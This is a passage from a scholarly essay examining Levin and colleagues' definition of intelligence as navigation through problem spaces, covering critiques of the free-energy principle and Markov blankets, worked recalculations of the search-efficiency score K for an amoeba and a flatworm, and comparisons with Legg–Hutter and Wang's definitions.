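The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote an essay with Levin in 2020, had defended a similar view for decades. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume the thing will do what its designer or natural selection shaped it to do. From the intentional stance, we credit it with beliefs and desires, and expect it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. People who play chess against a computer usually take the intentional stance, expecting it to defend its queen without tracing the currents in its circuits.

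For Dennett, having beliefs and desires is just being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. They are still not a matter of taste, because an observer chooses which stance to take but not whether it works. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict people's behaviour from physics alone. They could calculate every movement of a man driving home with a bottle of wine, but they would be astonished that a human who had only overheard his wife talking to him on the phone could predict his arrival too. Dennett thinks the Martians have missed a real pattern in human behaviour.

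A cell's goals could be real in the same sense, even if a complete chemical description never mentioned them. Fields and Levin differ from Dennett in two main ways. They don't require the system to behave like a rational believer, since a policy as simple as swimming and tumbling is enough. They also expect the description to help scientists change what the system does, as well as predict it.

### Critics of the free-energy principle

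Bruineberg and colleagues think the literature on active inference has confused a model with the thing it models. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s as features of statistical models, but many followers of Friston now treat them as physical boundaries. Bruineberg and colleagues compare this to a map on which rivers stand for real rivers but contour lines are only an aid to the reader. They call the original notion a Pearl blanket and the newer one a Friston blanket, and argue that the success of the first does nothing to justify the second.

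Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. A nerve cell in the spine can make the leg kick because a doctor taps the knee with a hammer or because the patient's brain sends a command. Suppose we draw this as a network and treat the command as the inside of the system. The doctor's hammer is then part of the Markov blanket, and so part of the patient's boundary, because it shares an effect with the command. If we know that the nerve cell fired, learning that the hammer struck makes a command less likely.

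Where the blanket lies depends on how much detail the modeller includes. The network could be called too crude, since the hammer acts on the nerve only through a tendon. But adding the tendon moves the blanket, and there is always another cause closer to the nerve that could be added, down to the ions at the last channel.

Friston's best-known demonstration, a 2013 simulation, has a similar weakness. Particles in a "primordial soup" appeared to form a blob with a surface like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that Friston treated the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and counted only electrochemical influences between particles, although the simulation also included other forces.

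Fields and Levin could accept much of this, because they already hold that spaces depend on an observer. It fits less well with their description of Markov blankets as structures that every identifiable system has. If the blanket is part of a scientist's model, its existence can't explain why an organism has a point of view of its own. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply to Bruineberg and colleagues that there is a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real. They may well be right, but anyone who uses blankets to explain an organism's point of view still has to say where on the continuum their own view falls.

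The principle also applies to many things. Bruineberg and colleagues mention studies that treat the Earth's climate and the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulates a steam engine's speed, as systems that minimise free energy. They consider this breadth a serious problem for anyone who wants the principle to pick out living or thinking systems. Defenders often embrace it. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls the principle "(almost) tautological" and compares it to the principle of least action in physics. Experiments can't refute the principle of least action, and it doesn't tell anyone how to throw a ball, but it can help a physicist simulate the ball's flight.

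On that reading, minimising free energy is no evidence that a cell is intelligent, because a steam engine's governor minimises it too. Whatever distinguishes the cell from the governor has to come from how well the cell navigates.

Other critics doubt that the principle is as general as its defenders claim. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) worked through its assumptions for very simple systems, in which the parts influence one another weakly and in proportion to their states. The assumptions held only in the narrow range of cases where the system and its environment affected each other symmetrically, a condition that living things rarely meet.

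Aguilera and colleagues also found that the free-energy description could be wrong about where a system was heading. The description gives the system's average motion for a given state of the blanket, ignoring how the system got there. In one of their examples, the system spirals inwards to a single resting point, but the averaged description has it moving away from that point. This is a serious defect in a theory of navigation, because the description would reverse the direction of the goal.

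*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. In computer simulations of two reacting chemicals, spots form that take in one chemical, grow, divide and die out when crowded, so they look like good candidates for having Markov blankets. Pearson measured the concentration of a chemical in the core of each spot and in a ring just outside it, then calculated how strongly the two were related. If the flow of chemicals across a spot's edge were a blanket, accounting for that flow should have almost eliminated this dependence, but the dependence rose by 73%.

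The burglar alarm helps explain why. Suppose a power surge can also set it off. Surges and cats have nothing to do with each other, but if you know the alarm rang and there was no surge, a cat becomes more likely. Two unrelated causes become linked once you know their shared effect. The flow across a spot's edge is such an effect, because it depends on the difference between the concentrations on either side. If the difference is 3 and the inside is at 8, the outside has to be at 5.

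When Pearson used the concentration at the edge instead of the flow, the dependence fell by only 19%. A band of the surroundings about as thick as the spot's radius did separate the inside from everything beyond the band. Pearson notes that this would happen in any system whose parts affect only their neighbours, so it isn't evidence that the spots infer anything.

Pearson compared spots at single moments, so another version of the theory remains possible. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, had already argued that blankets defined at single moments are rare, even in systems whose insides and outsides interact only through a boundary. They define a blanket over whole histories, so that the inside and outside are independent once we know everything that happened at the boundary over time. They also offer an algorithm that finds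 such boundaries in data, including moving ones, so modellers need not choose them by hand.

This partly answers the complaint of Bruineberg and colleagues. However, the algorithm found blankets in a burning fuse and Newton's cradle, the desk toy with swinging steel balls, as well as in a simulated cell. Beck and Ramstead themselves write that a blanket indicates a possible way to divide a system in two, "and nothing else".

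The definition of intelligence doesn't depend on this mathematics. Chis-Ciure and Levin's formal description of a problem space doesn't require a Markov blanket. If the free-energy principle failed, Fields and Levin would lose their general explanation of how systems come to have spaces of their own. But biologists could still propose a space and a goal for a flatworm and test whether it navigates that space toward that goal.

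### Can an observer call any end state a goal?

If observers propose the goals, they can wait to see where a system ends up and then claim that this was its goal. This problem arose with the xenobots, but it applies to any system.

Dennett considers an extreme case, a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description fits everything the lectern does, but Dennett rejects it because it predicts nothing we couldn't already predict by treating the lectern as a heavy piece of furniture. Fields and Levin can reply similarly, since they too expect a proposed goal to improve our predictions.

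To see how such a test might go, suppose the pond cell usually settles in a warm patch with plenty of sugar. One observer says its goal is sugar, a second says warmth, and a third says wherever the cell ends up. If an experimenter moves the sugar to cold water, the first two observers make opposite predictions, and one of them will be wrong. The third observer makes no prediction, so the experiment can't support that view.

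The test is fair only if the observer names the goal before the experiment and doesn't change it afterward. The two-headed flatworm experiments meet this standard, because researchers who had seen a worm regrow both heads could predict that it would do so again. But they could have predicted this from the pattern alone, without mentioning goals. The idea of a goal adds something only when it leads to a correct prediction about a new obstacle or a new way to intervene.

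Even then, two descriptions may fit the cell's behavior equally well. In the cell's pond, sugar and amino acids always occur together, so nothing that happens there could show which of them the cell seeks. An experimenter could separate them, or could add an artificial sweetener that activates the sugar receptor without feeding the cell. If the cell swims to the sweetener and starves, whether it succeeded or made a fatal mistake depends on whether its goal is defined as an active receptor or as food.

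Prediction can't fully settle this disagreement, because both observers can predict where the cell will swim and control it with sweetener. To say that the cell got something wrong, we seem to need a standard that doesn't depend on what an observer finds useful.

### Problems that belong to an organism

Many critics find that standard in the organism's need to keep itself alive. The starving cell has made a mistake because it will die, whatever anyone thinks its goal was. An insulin pump has no such stake, since its failure harms the patient and not the pump. Footnotes2Plato's *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin’s New Paradigm Biology* (2024) traces this idea to Aristotle and Kant, who observed that the parts of an organism produce one another for the sake of the whole. A pump doesn't fit that description, because its parts are made in a factory.

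The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, in *Incomplete Nature* (2011), tried to identify the simplest thing that could have an end of its own. He describes a hypothetical molecular system called an autogen. Some of its molecules speed up one another's production, and a by-product of these reactions assembles itself into a shell. The shell keeps the molecules from drifting apart, which would stop the reactions. If the shell breaks in a place with suitable raw materials, the reactions start again and produce the material for a new shell. Because each process maintains the conditions for the other, Deacon thinks an autogen would have a rudimentary self for whose benefit things could happen. A thermostat's target, by contrast, comes from the person who set it.

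On this view, a state is a goal if it helps the system go on existing. That answer is clear, but it fits some biological cases badly. When barium destroyed the flatworms' heads, the cells in them died by dismantling themselves. If a cell's only goal were its own survival, this would be a failure, yet such self-destruction is a normal and useful part of an animal's life. Critics can reply that the self is the organism, and the cell serves it. But then they also have to attribute goals at more than one level, much as Levin does. Humans also pursue goals that threaten their survival, and a soldier who dies to save others isn't making a mistake.

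Levin rejects a sharp line between organisms and machines. According to Footnotes2Plato, he treats the two words as practical labels for how we should interact with a system, and he attributes mind to things when doing so helps him make experimental predictions. On this view, the pump and the starving cell differ in how much they can do and in which interventions work on them. Levin's experiments don't need to settle whether the cell's problem is *its own*. Those who think intelligence requires a stake in the outcome will find that the definition leaves out the most important part.

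The systems biologist Johannes Jaeger, one of Levin's harshest critics, wrote a blog post called *Why TAME is lame*, referring to Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*. According to Footnotes2Plato, which takes Levin's side on several points, Jaeger's main complaint is that Levin exaggerates the role of bioelectric fields in development and especially in evolution. Jaeger also argues that Levin's experimental work presupposes a particular metaphysics. Footnotes2Plato disagrees, on the grounds that Levin writes little about metaphysics in his published articles.

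### Framing a problem before searching

Another of Jaeger's arguments applies to any definition of intelligence as search. In a 2024 article on what they call relevance realization, Jaeger and colleagues distinguish small worlds from large ones. In a small world, such as a game of chess, somebody has already specified the possible states, the legal moves and what counts as winning. Organisms live in a large world, where most problems are ill-defined and any of countless features might matter. Before an organism can search for a solution, it has to pick out what is relevant, which turns part of the large world into a small one.

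Pezzulo and Levin give the example of a thirsty castaway. Once we have listed a fire, a passing ship and a sailor with fresh water, the castaway only has to find the right sequence of moves to get a drink. But much of the cleverness lay in seeing that a fire could help with thirst, and a theorist who includes the fire in the problem space has already done that part for the castaway.

Treating framing as a search through possible framings moves the difficulty up a level, because something then has to specify that space too. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can carry out relevance realization as a whole. They trace relevance realization to the way organisms continually produce and maintain themselves, which gives them reasons to care about some features of the world and ignore others. Jaeger still defends a deep difference between organisms and machines. Brain Inspired's *BI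 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026) is an interview about *The Cyborg Myth*, in which he argues that people could not seamlessly replace themselves with machine parts over time.

Fields and Levin partly answer this question when they argue that a system constructs its own spaces. The pond cell builds a food scale and a sunlight scale from what it senses. A babbling human infant learns which sounds and movements matter before it has any definite problem to solve. The regress can also stop at an inherited starting point, since evolution supplies every organism with sensors, actions and a few initial preferences.

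This shows how an organism could frame problems in terms of things it can already detect, but not how it comes to detect something new or to treat a familiar thing in a wholly new way, as the castaway does with the fire. Jaeger and colleagues are right that the definition doesn't address this. Their stronger conclusion, that no algorithm could do it, is much harder to establish. Nobody has written down a general method for finding what is relevant, but that doesn't prove that none exists.

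### Spaces that nobody can list in advance

The mathematician Giuseppe Longo, the theoretical biologist Maël Montévil and the complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman made a related argument about evolution in a 2012 paper, *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*. Physicists can say in advance which quantities describe a planet's motion, so they can plot its path through a fixed space of positions and momenta. Longo and colleagues argue that biology has no such space, because evolution keeps creating new functions that nobody could have listed beforehand.

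Their everyday example is a screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or prop a door, and no procedure can list everything else it might do. Their biological example is the swim bladder, which many fish use to control their depth. It probably evolved from the lungs of early fish, and it also created a new place for bacteria or worms to live. Before swim bladders existed, nobody could have used "depth control by swim bladder" as a coordinate to locate an animal.

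The argument affects some of Levin's spaces more than others. A flatworm's genes stay nearly the same throughout its life, so a biologist can list the axes of its gene-expression space, even though the space is too large to explore. Over evolutionary time, genes duplicate and diverge, which adds new axes. Anatomical space is more open from the start. Three numbers can describe many coiled shells but not a shell's spines or a snail without a shell, so the observer may have to add coordinates for each new kind of body.

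A defender of this definition can point out that a navigator doesn't need a list of every state. A chess player considers a few moves from the current position and never sees most of the positions the rules allow. Similarly, a cell needs only some moves it can make now and some way to tell whether they help. The comparison is imperfect because the rules of chess determine every possible position, and nothing comparable determines every possible function. But it does show that short-term navigation doesn't require a complete list.

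The observer's choice of problem space makes navigation harder to measure. Chis-Ciure and Levin compare a system's search with a blind one, and the effort a blind search takes depends on how many options the observer includes in the space. If two biologists list different sets of options for the same flatworm, they can watch the same recovery and disagree about how impressive it was.

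## Can competence at navigation be measured?

Researchers can measure competence at navigation in a particular task by comparing the resources a system uses to reach its goal with those a blind search would use. Chis-Ciure and Levin propose such a score, called search efficiency or K, and calculate it for an amoeba and a flatworm. The hard part is deciding which moves the blind search may make and how much of the resources each move uses. For the flatworm, these decisions can change the score from 21 to below zero.

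### How the score works

The formula is

K = log₁₀(blind cost / agent's cost)

The blind cost is the average cost for a searcher that picks randomly among its available moves, and the agent's cost is the average for the real system. Both costs refer to the same problem space, with the same states, moves, constraints, evaluation and horizon. In the five-state row, the blind walker needed 16 steps on average and the navigator needed 4. If every step has the same cost, K = log₁₀(16/4), or about 0.6.

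A score of 0 means the system does no better than chance, and each additional point means its search is ten times more efficient. Scores can also be negative. The greedy climber that stops at B never reaches E, so its cost is infinite and its K is minus infinity. A system that reaches its goal 99 times in 100 and otherwise never arrives also scores minus infinity, because one infinite cost makes the average infinite. Experimenters would have to set a time limit or report the success rate separately.

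Chis-Ciure and Levin chose blind search as the standard because it favours no species. If we scored a slime mould against a rat, we would be assuming that rats are the standard for intelligence. Chis-Ciure and Levin expect the objection that every organism obviously beats blind search, and reply that putting a number on the advantage lets researchers compare organisms, run statistical tests and find out when they are wrong.

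The blind-search baseline doesn't affect a comparison between two systems in the same space, such as two rats in one maze. It cancels when we subtract one K from the other, so the difference depends only on the ratio of the two systems' own search effort. The baseline matters when researchers compare systems in different spaces, such as an amoeba and a flatworm, because the result then depends on whether the two blind searches are comparable.

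### Keeping the comparison fair

Chis-Ciure and Levin require the blind searcher to face the same constraints as the agent and use the same resources for each move. Suppose the blind walker in the row could also waste moves by walking into the wall at A. Its trip would take 20 steps on average instead of 16, and the navigator's K would rise to 0.7 only because the blind walker had a handicap.

Even when the navigator and the blind walker are subject to the same rules, the observer still has to decide how big the space is. Suppose we add four more states to the left of A and move the wall beyond them. The navigator still goes from A to E in 4 moves, but the blind walker now often wanders left and needs 48. K rises from 0.6 to 1.1, although the navigator has done nothing different.

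K also depends on the distance to the goal. Chis-Ciure and Levin write that K automatically adjusts for the difficulty of a task because both costs grow with the space. But the two costs can grow at different rates. In a row where the goal is 100 moves away, a blind walk takes 10,000 steps and a direct route takes 100, so the navigator scores 2, though it follows the same rule as before and has only gone further. K therefore describes a system and a task together, and a high score may reflect a long task.

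They also say that K is additive, so researchers can score the parts of a complicated search and add the results. This works for a lock with two ten-digit dials that opens only when both are right. Random guesses take 100 tries on average, and a thief who has narrowed each dial to two digits needs 4. The thief's K is 1.4, the sum of 0.7 for each dial.

Adding K values doesn't work for successive parts of a journey. From A to C, the blind walker takes 4 steps and the navigator 2, so K is 0.3. From C to E, they take 12 and 2, so K is 0.8. The sum is 1.1, but K for the whole trip is 0.6. Chis-Ciure and Levin do state that the stages' ratios of blind to navigator steps must multiply, and here they don't, because the steps in successive stages add up. The condition matters because they hope to use additivity to find which levels of an organism contribute most to its intelligence. That would work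 only where a blind search has to get every level right at once.

### An amoeba ten body lengths from its target

The first of their two worked cases is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a soil amoeba that crawls by pushing out bulges called pseudopods. It can follow cyclic AMP, a chemical that starving amoebae release and that draws them together. Chis-Ciure and Levin fill in the five parts of its problem space as follows.

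| Part | In the amoeba |
|---|---|
| States | About 500 patches of the cell's surface |
| Moves | Pushing out a pseudopod of about 3 micrometres, roughly every 15 seconds |
| Constraints | Tension in the cell's outer layer and a limited area of membrane |
| Evaluation | Energy used per unit of distance |
| Horizon | About one step of 0.3 seconds, the time cyclic AMP takes to diffuse across the cell |

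They regard their values for the horizon as educated guesses. For the flatworm, they estimate about 22,000 steps by counting one step for each second of the roughly six hours its stem cells spend in the stage before division. They describe the difference as a large expansion in predictive depth. But a process can take six hours without involving any prediction, as when dough rises.

The calculation of K uses little of this table. It concerns the position of the whole cell in a dish, which the list of states leaves out. The cell has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. To estimate the blind time, Chis-Ciure and Levin use the cell's motility coefficient, which measures how fast its random wandering spreads it over an area. They take a value of 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute, so

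blind time ≈ distance² / motility = 100² / 30 to 100² / 40 = 333 to 250 minutes

An amoeba moving by chance would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. The reported time for an amoeba that follows the chemical is 100 seconds, which is 150 to 200 times faster and makes K about 2.2.

The 100 seconds looks far too short, since the cell would have to crawl at 60 micrometres a minute. Song, Nadkarni and colleagues (2006), in *Dictyostelium discoideum chemotaxis*, tracked amoebae in steady gradients of cyclic AMP and found an average speed of about 9 micrometres a minute in the best of these gradients. The figures in the table also rule out 60, because a cell that advances 3 micrometres every 15 seconds covers at most 12 micrometres a minute. At about 10 micrometres a minute, the trip takes 600 seconds and K falls to about 1.5. This correction and the other recalculations below are not in Chis-Ciure and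 Levin's article.

The motility is also uncertain. Chis-Ciure and Levin take it from *Hypoxia triggers collective aerotactic migration in Dictyostelium discoideum* (Cochet-Escartin, Demircigil and colleagues, 2021) and say the range covers normal and slightly low oxygen. But Cochet-Escartin and colleagues measured 28 and 40 in very low oxygen, which makes the cells more active, and only 19 in normal air.

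A larger problem is that an amoeba with no signal to follow doesn't wander at random. In *Persistent Cell Motion in the Absence of External Signals*, Li, Nørrelykke and Cox (2008) put single amoebae on a surface without food, about a thousand cell diameters apart, and followed them for up to ten hours. The cells kept roughly the same heading for about nine minutes at a time. They zigzagged, and a left turn was about twice as likely to be followed by a right turn as by another left. In simulations, cells moving this way found 1.6 to 2.4 times as many targets per hour as cells on a random walk, and about half as many as cells moving in a straight line.

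We therefore have to decide whether the zigzag belongs to the amoeba's skill or to the baseline. Because the blind time is distance² / motility and the agent's time is distance / speed, the formula reduces to

K = log₁₀(distance × speed / motility)

The table below applies it to a trip of 100 micrometres at 10 micrometres a minute, using four possible baselines. The motility in the first baseline comes from extending a 3-micrometre pseudopod in a random direction every 15 seconds, and the motility in the last comes from the speed and persistence that Li and colleagues measured.

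| Baseline | Motility (square micrometres a minute) | K |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudopods in random directions | 9 | 2.0 |
| Cell in normal oxygen | 19 | 1.7 |
| Cell in low oxygen | 30 to 40 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Starving cell that keeps its heading | 128 | 0.9 |

The first row is closest to what Chis-Ciure and Levin mean by a blind search, and it brings K back almost to their original figure. The last row describes what a hungry amoeba does when it has no signal. The amoeba beats chance in every row, but the factor ranges from about 8 to about 110.

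If an organism's own movement is used as the baseline, becoming a better searcher can lower its score. *Food Searching Strategy of Amoeboid Cells by Starvation Induced Run Length Extension* (Van Haastert and Bosgraaf, 2009) reports that amoebae starved for five hours spread over more than ten times the area they covered after one hour. They moved no faster, but they turned less. If we used the hungrier cell as its own baseline, its K for following a signal would drop by about 1.

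Finally, distance² / motility is roughly the time a wanderer takes to get 100 micrometres away in any direction. Reaching one particular spot takes longer, and how much longer depends on how far the wanderer can stray. For a target 20 micrometres wide in the middle of a round dish 2 millimetres wide, K is about 3.5 with a motility of 35. Chis-Ciure and Levin correctly say that dividing by twice the motility, rather than by the motility, changes K by only 0.3, but the size of the dish changes it by much more.

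### The flatworm's score of 21

The second case is the flatworms that regrew their heads in barium. Chis-Ciure and Levin compare the 37 days the worms needed with the time a blind search through gene-expression space would take. About 2,700 transcripts had changed in the tolerant heads, and they suppose that ten of these had to change together. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten from 2,700. If each of the worm's 100,000 stem cells tries one new set in every 30-hour cycle of division, it takes 5.6 × 10²² cycles to try them all, or about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. Since 37 days is 3.2 million seconds,

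K = log₁₀(6 × 10²⁷ / 3.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 21

The worm would then be about 10²¹ times faster than chance. (The article also calls this saving "roughly ten-billion-fold", which would be a K of only 10.)

Chis-Ciure and Levin regard 21 as a minimum because the count leaves out genes whose changes were too small to detect and the ways a cell can alter proteins after making them. They also allow for 100,000 cells searching at once, which lowers K by 5. But the score depends mostly on the untested assumption of ten genes. The next table keeps their cells, cycles and 37 days, and varies the number of genes and the pool they come from.

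| Genes that must change together | From 90 | From 2,700 | From 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 6.3 | 21.3 | 30.0 |
| Five | 1.2 | 8.6 | 13.0 |
| Three | −1.4 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Two | −1.5 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

The pool size of 90 is the number of genes that might be specific to barium in the later experiment by Kapsetaki and colleagues. A pool of 20,000 is roughly the whole genome, which a blind search would have to cover if nothing indicated which genes mattered. Chis-Ciure and Levin were cautious in this respect. But if only two of the 2,700 genes had to change, a blind search would take about 45 days, and the worm's 37 days would be unremarkable. In the negative cases, a blind search would have been faster than the worm.

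The 37 days also include the time needed to grow a head, whereas the blind search only has to find the right genes. The comparison therefore breaks the rule that we must count the same work for both searches. This mismatch hardly matters when K is 21, but it matters a great deal when K is near 0.

The calculation also assumes that only one set of ten genes works. If a million sets worked, K would fall by 6. We don't know how many sets would work, but working combinations can be common in biology. In the simulated lobster circuits of Prinz and colleagues, 2.2% of all combinations produced a normal rhythm. At that rate, at least one of 100,000 stem cells would almost certainly find a solution in the first cycle.

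A different problem arises if each of the ten genes helps by itself, because the search is then like the bicycle lock with clicking dials. The worm's cells could test all 2,700 genes in one cycle, keep any change that helped and pass it on to the others, so they would need at most ten cycles, or 12.5 days. A worm that followed this greedy rule, with no detours or look-ahead, would score 21.7, slightly more than the real worm. We therefore can't tell from a score of 21 whether the worm did anything cleverer than keep changes that helped.

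A fixed, inherited response can score well too. Suppose a gut bacterium with 4,000 genes switches on the three it needs to digest milk sugar. It has picked one set out of about ten billion at the first attempt, so its K, counted in attempts, is 10. Natural selection found this response and the bacterium inherited it without searching, but the high K is still attributed to the bacterium.

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that choosing the blind search is itself an inference. In their example, a small piece of brain has 10,000 neurons and a million synapses. A blind search could vary the strengths of the synapses, the rates at which the neurons fire or the exact sequences of pulses, and each choice would give a different K. They think K is useful because it forces researchers to make such choices openly. That seems right, since nobody could have drawn up the table above without stating their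 assumptions. At present, though, the value of 21 depends more on the assumption of ten genes than on the worm itself.

### A bead that outscores the amoeba

A system can also get a high K without doing anything. Take a plastic bead with a radius of 5 micrometres, about the size of a small cell, that is 50 kilograms per cubic metre denser than water. Its goal is the bottom of a dish, 100 micrometres below. Standard physics gives its sinking speed and the rate at which it would diffuse if it had no extra weight:

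sinking speed = 2 × density difference × *g* × radius² / (9 × viscosity) ≈ 2.7 micrometres per second

diffusion = *k* × temperature / (6π × viscosity × radius) ≈ 0.043 square micrometres per second

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. The bead sinks to the bottom in about 37 seconds. By diffusion alone, the trip would take some 230,000 seconds, or nearly three days. K is therefore about 3.8, which is higher than the amoeba's even on Chis-Ciure and Levin's original figures.

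One reply is that the bead's weight belongs to the problem space, so a blind bead would sink just as well and K would be 0. This is reasonable, but it requires us to decide in advance which influences belong to the system and which to its surroundings. That is easy for a bead but harder for a cell in a developing embryo, which may be pushed one way by signals from its neighbours. The cell would score lower if those signals were counted as part of the space than if they were counted as part of its policy.

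Another reply is that K depends on which cost is measured. Chis-Ciure and Levin define K by energetic cost, in units such as joules or molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, but both of their worked cases use time. Time and energy give the same K only if the system uses energy at the same rate in both searches. The amoeba may not, because Song and colleagues found that cells moved about twice as fast in a good gradient as without cyclic AMP. If moving twice as fast doubles the fuel they use per minute, K is 0.3 lower when measured by energy than by time.

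Counting energy would exclude the bead. In the blind search, the bead drifts by diffusion and uses no energy of its own, while a sinking bead gives up energy as it falls, so K is minus infinity. But counting energy wouldn't exclude a wind-up toy car that someone has pointed at its target. The car uses far less energy than one that turns at random, although it is no more sensitive to where it is going. Likewise, in the five-state row, the system that always steps right uses energy on every move and scores 0.6, the same as the navigator.

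### Adding obstacles

The best reply is that efficiency alone isn't enough for Chis-Ciure and Levin, whose definition also requires success "despite unforeseen obstacles". The bead fails this requirement, because if we slide a glass shelf under it, it will stay on the shelf. However, the formula for K has no term for obstacles, so experimenters have to add obstacles to the trials and measure K again.

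The five-state row shows why this helps. Suppose a climber behaves greedily nine times out of ten and otherwise steps at random where it has a choice. We run it in the original row, where C is worse than B, and in the smoothed row, where C has a viability of 3.5. A pause counts as a move.

| System | K in the smoothed row | K in the original row |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always steps right | 0.60 | 0.60 |
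| Climber with random moves | 0.57 | −0.20 |

In the smoothed row, the three systems score almost the same. When there is a dip at C, the climber waits so long at B that it does worse than a blind walk. The system that always steps right handles the dip, but it fails if we block the way from D to E and open a side path. A researcher who measured K only once, in an easy space, would miss most of these differences.

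Cell biologists have compared how well cells navigate by racing them through a maze. *A Worldwide Competition to Compare the Speed and Chemotactic Accuracy* (Skoge, Wong and colleagues, 2016) describes a race in which 14 laboratories entered cells they had selected or modified to compete. The maze was a millimetre long, with channels 5 micrometres wide and 10 high, and the cells had to get through it by following a chemical from the finish. Some laboratories entered the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, and others entered HL60 cells, a human line that can develop into something like white blood cells. The HL60 cells that finished moved at 18 micrometres a minute, compared with 8 for the amoebae. But the winners were *Dictyostelium* cells, which took 48 of the first 100 places. They were slower than the HL60 cells that came second but followed the chemical more accurately.

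This race also shows how much the result depends on whether we measure distance travelled or time. Accuracy affects the distance and speed doesn't, but when we measure time, a fast cell can make up for wrong turns.

The maze is a weaker test than the definition needs, because the chemical spreads through the same channels as the cells, so a cell that always moves towards a higher concentration is following a route that is already open. A stricter test would use a barrier that lets the chemical through but stops the cell, such as a fine mesh with a gap at one side. A cell that only climbed the gradient would press against the mesh, as James's iron filings press against the card. To reach the gap, a cell would have to move away from the strongest signal, like Levin's dog at the fence.

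A cell that reached the gap might have got there by chance, so the experimenters would need to compare it with a simulated climber that has the same speed and the same amount of random movement. Both would search the same space, so the blind-search baseline would cancel out, along with most of the uncertainty about motility and dish size. The experimenters would also have to change the gap's position from trial to trial and record how many cells never reached it.

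The same approach could remove the flatworm calculation's reliance on a guess that a blind search must get ten genes right. Researchers could give barium-adapted worms a drug that blocks one of the channels they now rely on. If the worms lost their heads and grew new ones with the drug still present, they would have found another way to adapt. Researchers could then compare how long this took in worms that had overcome a similar block before and in worms that had not. The difference in K would depend only on the two recovery times.

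## How does this definition compare with other general definitions of intelligence?

The navigation definition is easier to meet than most other general definitions. A system can count as intelligent if it reaches one goal in one space from different starting points and despite obstacles. Other definitions that mention neither humans nor brains require success in many environments, quick learning or good use of limited resources. The choice of definition can affect whether cells count as intelligent, because they often do a few things very well and can't do much else.

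### Success in many environments

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−C(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. C is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. (Legg and Hutter write this as K, but it has nothing to do with search efficiency.)

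Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only three environments, two simple ones of 3 and 5 bits and a game of 20 bits. A specialist that plays the game perfectly and earns nothing elsewhere scores 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.000001. A generalist that earns 0.6 in each simple environment and nothing in the game scores 0.6 × (1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.09. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result, and rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps statistics on which actions have earned a reward.

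They agree with Levin about detours. In one of their examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Resting for the first two turns earns about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding earns 0.25. An agent that looks one turn ahead nearly always rests, while one that looks two turns ahead climbs. The greedy climber and the navigator in the five-state row differ in the same way.

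Cells would score badly on this measure, because most of the environments in the sum have nothing to do with sugar, barium or missing limbs. Humans might not score very well either. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms would score higher. The agent also receives its goal from outside, as a reward signal. A flatworm receives no such signal, so a biologist would have to decide what counts as its reward, and that choice would matter as much as the observer's choice does for Fields and Levin.

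The weights can also be disputed. No program can calculate C for every environment, and its value depends on the programming language, so the choice of language can change how two agents rank. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Biologists have another reason to doubt the weights, because an organism's ancestors had to survive in a few particular environments, no matter how long the programs describing those environments would be.

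### Limited knowledge and resources

Legg and Hutter consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to add limits on resources to a definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

Search efficiency gives the same result for the rat, although it is a ratio of the resources used by a blind search and by the agent. Each move uses the same amount in both searches, so a brain that needs fewer resources per move reduces both totals and leaves the ratio unchanged. Wasted moves lower the score. Legg and Hutter's formula can also penalise them, because an agent that learns slowly collects less reward. It leaves out only the amount of computation behind each action.

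*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) takes the opposite view and defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Wang's reason, given in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, is that every real system has finite hardware, which limits how much data it can hold and how fast it can process that data. This fits cells well. If a cell had unlimited time, it could test all 3 × 10³⁶ sets of ten genes, and finding the right one would not take intelligence. The navigation definition is closer to Wang's than to Legg and Hutter's because it treats the shortage of time and energy as the reason a search needs intelligence.

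Wang and Levin differ more about success. Chen (2026) explains in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that adaptation in Wang's sense refers to effort more than outcome, so a system that makes full use of what it knows can be intelligent and still fail. For example, the pond cell that swims to an artificial sweetener and starves made reasonable use of its only sugar sensor. It could get some credit under Wang's definition, but it would fail on a measure of competence with food as the goal. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success a slightly larger role, which would be closer to how people talk about animals and human experts.

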